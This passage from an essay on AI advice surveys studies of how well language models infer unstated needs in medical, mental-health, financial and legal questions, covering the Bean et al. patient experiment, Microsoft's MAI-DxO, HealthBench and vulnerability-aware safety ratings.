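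| What the thread says about the finance ministry | A good answer | What a bad answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| It has ruled out new taxes until after the election | Leads with other options and mentions a tax only for later | The model missed the constraint or didn't act on it |
| It is open to new taxes | Considers a tax alongside the other options | The model avoids taxes whether or not there is a reason to |
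| Nothing | Asks, states an assumption or covers both cases | The model hides the fact that it is guessing |

People who have handled real commissions should write the threads and agree on the answers before any model sees them. They would also need to keep the important sentence from standing out, because in a real thread it might be half a line in a message about something else.

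## How well do models infer what is needed in medical and other professional advice?

Researchers have tested models on medical advice more thoroughly than on policy advice. In one large experiment, members of the public who had a model's help judged medical problems much less well than the models did alone.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to act as patients. The experiment ran between August and October 2024. Participants read about a medical problem that could arise at home, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They then chose a response on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

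Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) |
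|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without a model. Participants with a model chose the best course of action in at most 44.2% of their final answers, about as often as people without one.

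### Where the advice got lost

The figures for conditions show roughly where things went wrong. On average, the three models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario and 69% of the time when talking to a participant. This 26-point drop covers everything that went wrong before the model named the condition, including details that users left out and questions that the model didn't ask. Participants included a relevant condition in their own answers at most 34.5% of the time, so more than half of the total loss came from suggestions that they received but didn't include.

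Participants had a hard choice because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. They may have been less likely than the models to name a relevant condition partly because they listed fewer conditions.

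Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other nine. The researchers didn't count how often a model failed to ask a useful question, so we don't know how many of those nine conversations a better question would have helped.

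Some of the models' mistakes resemble those in simpler tests. Twice, a model gave too much weight to a term that wasn't central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia", as models in DRInQ did with single details of a scene. Users also asked narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the models' replies could be. Taylor's librarians would have recognised these as compromised questions and asked what had prompted them.

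Other mistakes had nothing to do with inferring what someone wanted. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and had to pick out details from a written description. Someone with a real headache would probably describe it more carefully, but might also be frightened or not know which details matter. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how much real patients leave out. The models tested are also several generations older than those of December 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions, but neither improvement would necessarily help a user pick the right suggestion out of several.

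### Replacing the patients with models

Testing with real people is slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with the same three models giving advice, the results looked much better. The simulated patients chose the best course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time.

The simulated patients also behaved far more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best course of action in all ten runs or in none. When the task was to name conditions, their scores on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it. A developer who relied on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem and wouldn't have known which scenarios to fix.

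Exam questions were no better as a guide to how well users would do. The models also answered 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from a test based on medical licensing exams. They usually passed, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

### A system that asks the questions

In Bean's experiment, people had to decide what to tell the model, whereas the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) decides what to ask. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* about the system. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22%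 without them. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which turns each published case into a four-step simulation.

1. The system receives two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, whom antibiotics haven't helped.
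2. It can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or commit itself to a diagnosis.
3. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers specific requests. It refuses vague ones, so the system has to name a particular blood test instead of asking for "blood work".
4. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged.

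MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third looks for contrary evidence, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks for errors. The panel tries to choose questions and tests that could change the diagnosis, which is close to calculating the value of a clarifying question.

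A single question helped in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the system considered what a patient might be exposed to in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

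The panel accounts for only part of the high scores. In the 2025 version, o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% with the panel, which mainly helped by cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from it. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a news article in Ukrainian, reports that stronger underlying models also account for much of the improvement in the *Science* paper, where the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even the simple prompt told models to ask enough questions to reach a diagnosis, so the results, like those for the agents that questioned Upwork clients, show that models can ask useful questions when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

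The physicians were also at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study couldn't look anything up and spent about 12 minutes on each case.

### What a patient who answers everything leaves untested

The gatekeeper answers every specific question clearly and correctly, in clinical language. If the case file doesn't contain the answer, it makes up a finding that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues did this because replying "not available" would have revealed that a question was off track. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

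Unlike the gatekeeper, real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and don't know the results of tests they had years ago. Someone being treated for alcohol withdrawal might also be ashamed of having drunk hand sanitiser and deny it at first, whereas the gatekeeper had no reason to hide it. The test therefore measures whether a system asks the right questions, but not whether it can ask them in a way that gets honest and complete answers.

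The simulation also leaves out the beginning and the end of a consultation. A physician has already picked out the important facts for the opening summary. One summary mentions "hypoxemic respiratory failure" and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%, details a patient at home would be unlikely to type into a chatbot. Every case also calls for a diagnosis, whereas a real patient might want to know whether she can fly on Saturday. The simulation stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't test whether a patient understands, believes and follows the advice. Bean's participants lost more at that stage than at any other.

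The difficult cases also include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms. The car-wash tests had the same weakness until researchers added matching questions without the constraint. A system that looked for serious disease in everyone would do much better on the difficult medical cases than in a general practice, where many patients mainly need to hear that nothing is wrong.

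Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study should show whether the system can get the information it needs from real people. Testing whether patients act on its advice would require another study.

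### Giving credit for asking

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores single replies instead of whole consultations. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write criteria for what a good reply to each one should include or avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. If a reply meets the criteria in a set M, and P is the set of criteria worth positive points, then:

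score = (total points of the criteria in M) ÷ (total points of the criteria in P)

Seeking context is one of the benchmark's seven themes. Suppose a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. A physician might give 8 points for asking about the weight, 4 for explaining why it matters and −9 for stating a dose without it. A reply that asks and explains scores 12 ÷ 12 = 1. A reply that explains why weight matters but states a dose anyway gets 4 − 9 = −5 points. (These criteria are invented.)

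This method solves one of the problems with preference training because it can give a model points for asking a question before anyone has answered it. But the score covers only one reply, so it doesn't measure whether a patient would understand the question or how the model would use the answer. Models in the original study scored lower on seeking context than on referring emergencies.

OpenAI's newer models do better on health questions generally. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. But models with similar overall scores could still differ in how often they ask for missing information, because replies can also earn points for accuracy and completeness.

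### The same advice for different people

A reply that is safe for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects safety ratings. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. They based the questions on Reddit posts and worded them so that anyone might ask them.

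People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the client's profile and once with it. The table gives approximate averages.

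| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Health advice, with the profile | Financial advice, with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The same answers dropped from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" when the judge had a profile showing that the client was highly vulnerable. Without the profile, a judge seems to rate answers for an average user, much as a model writes for one when it has no information about the person asking.

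In this first experiment, the models couldn't have known about the client's problems, so the low ratings don't mean they had overlooked anything. They could still have asked, or said when their advice would be unsafe. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, such as "I have $15,000 in credit card debt". For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but was still about a point lower than when the judge didn't have the profile.

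The remaining gap may be because the models failed to use the facts they had, or because they needed others. The judge had all 14 facts in the profile, while the models were given at most five. Giving the models the whole profile would have helped to show which explanation was right. If the rating had stayed low, either the models weren't using the information or the judge was marking down almost any advice to someone with so many problems.

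The judge is the study's main weakness. The researchers refined its instructions on sample answers but didn't check its ratings against experts'. They also warn that the exact size of the drop depends on their prompt, scale and choice of judge. The drop itself is more convincing, because it occurred in all three models and both subjects.

The researchers also asked 100 regular users of language models per topic which facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. On average, the two groups' top fives shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for finance. This suggests that people know which facts are relevant. But these users chose from a list, which reminded them of facts they might otherwise have left out. Bean's participants also had the facts in front of them, yet more than half of the sampled first messages were incomplete.

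Developers can also get some of the missing facts without asking the user. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting users in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data to their ChatGPT conversations (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). This data could reveal a chronic illness that the user forgot to mention, but it is less likely to show that the user lives alone, can't afford a prescription or is asking on behalf of a sister.

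### Signs of danger

Missing an implied meaning is most serious when someone may be at risk of suicide but doesn't say so. The clue may be a combination, such as a recent loss mentioned alongside an otherwise ordinary request for information. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), written for an app maker's website, reviews published tests. In one test, GPT-4o simply supplied the information that such a message asked for. In another, a health chatbot displayed its crisis notice in only four of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

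The most extensive recent evidence comes from an evaluation of 77 model variants that the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. The models were released between May 2024 and July 2026 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, using anonymised information about real conversations to make them more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes did badly when the signs were less clear, as in stories or role-play about suicide.

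In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported in October on research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to sources of help. Models also noticed the problem but failed to act on it when given impossible requests, but in a mental-health crisis that failure could lead to a user's death.

A model can also infer danger where there is none. A novelist may write about suicide for the same reasons as any other subject, and treating every such request as an emergency would be useless to the novelist and might teach other users to hide what they feel. But missing real danger is much worse than asking an unnecessary question. Suppose that only one in 50 people who send a certain kind of ambiguous message is in danger. The model should still ask all of them how they are doing, because answering would take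 the other 49 only a few seconds. A paired test would show whether a model was simply asking everyone.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier tests focused on emergencies. Its benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, also covers everyday conversations about topics such as stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. These conversations are useful for testing whether a model reads too much into a message, because a good reply is often ordinary practical advice.

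The danger can also come from another person. Someone who asks how to remove a tracking app from her phone may not mention that her partner installed it. If she follows correct instructions and removes it, the partner may notice and become violent. An adviser should therefore first ask who might have installed the app, or warn her that removing it could alert them. This constraint is unstated, like the need to bring the car to the car wash, but the model can't infer it from the task alone. It has to draw on information about how abusers behave and allow for the possibility that the user lives with one.

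### Other professional work

Clients' briefs to professionals vary a great deal in how much they explain. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on work that professionals in 44 occupations wrote up as detailed assignments, with any files needed. In one experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, partly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

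The result is useful because the underlying job stayed the same, but it combines several kinds of missing information. A skilled accountant wouldn't need to be told how to approach a familiar problem, but couldn't guess which of two formats a client prefers. A human professional might also have done worse with the shorter brief, particularly if they couldn't ask the client anything. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the agents that questioned simulated Upwork clients in 2026 recovered much of what their briefs left out.

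Kempermann's financial questions come closer to a client's request for advice, since the question stays fixed while the client's circumstances change. But the judge rated only how safe the answers were, not whether the models asked for the information they needed. A test could measure whether models ask by varying one fact that a professional would certainly ask about.

Legal advice would suit such a test because one fact can reverse the answer. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter telling her landlord that she will stop paying rent until he repairs the heating. A lawyer would want to know where she lives, what her lease says and whether she already owes rent, since withholding rent could get her evicted. Researchers could attach her lease and payment record to the request and change only the payment record, so that she has paid every month in one version and missed the last two months in the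 other.
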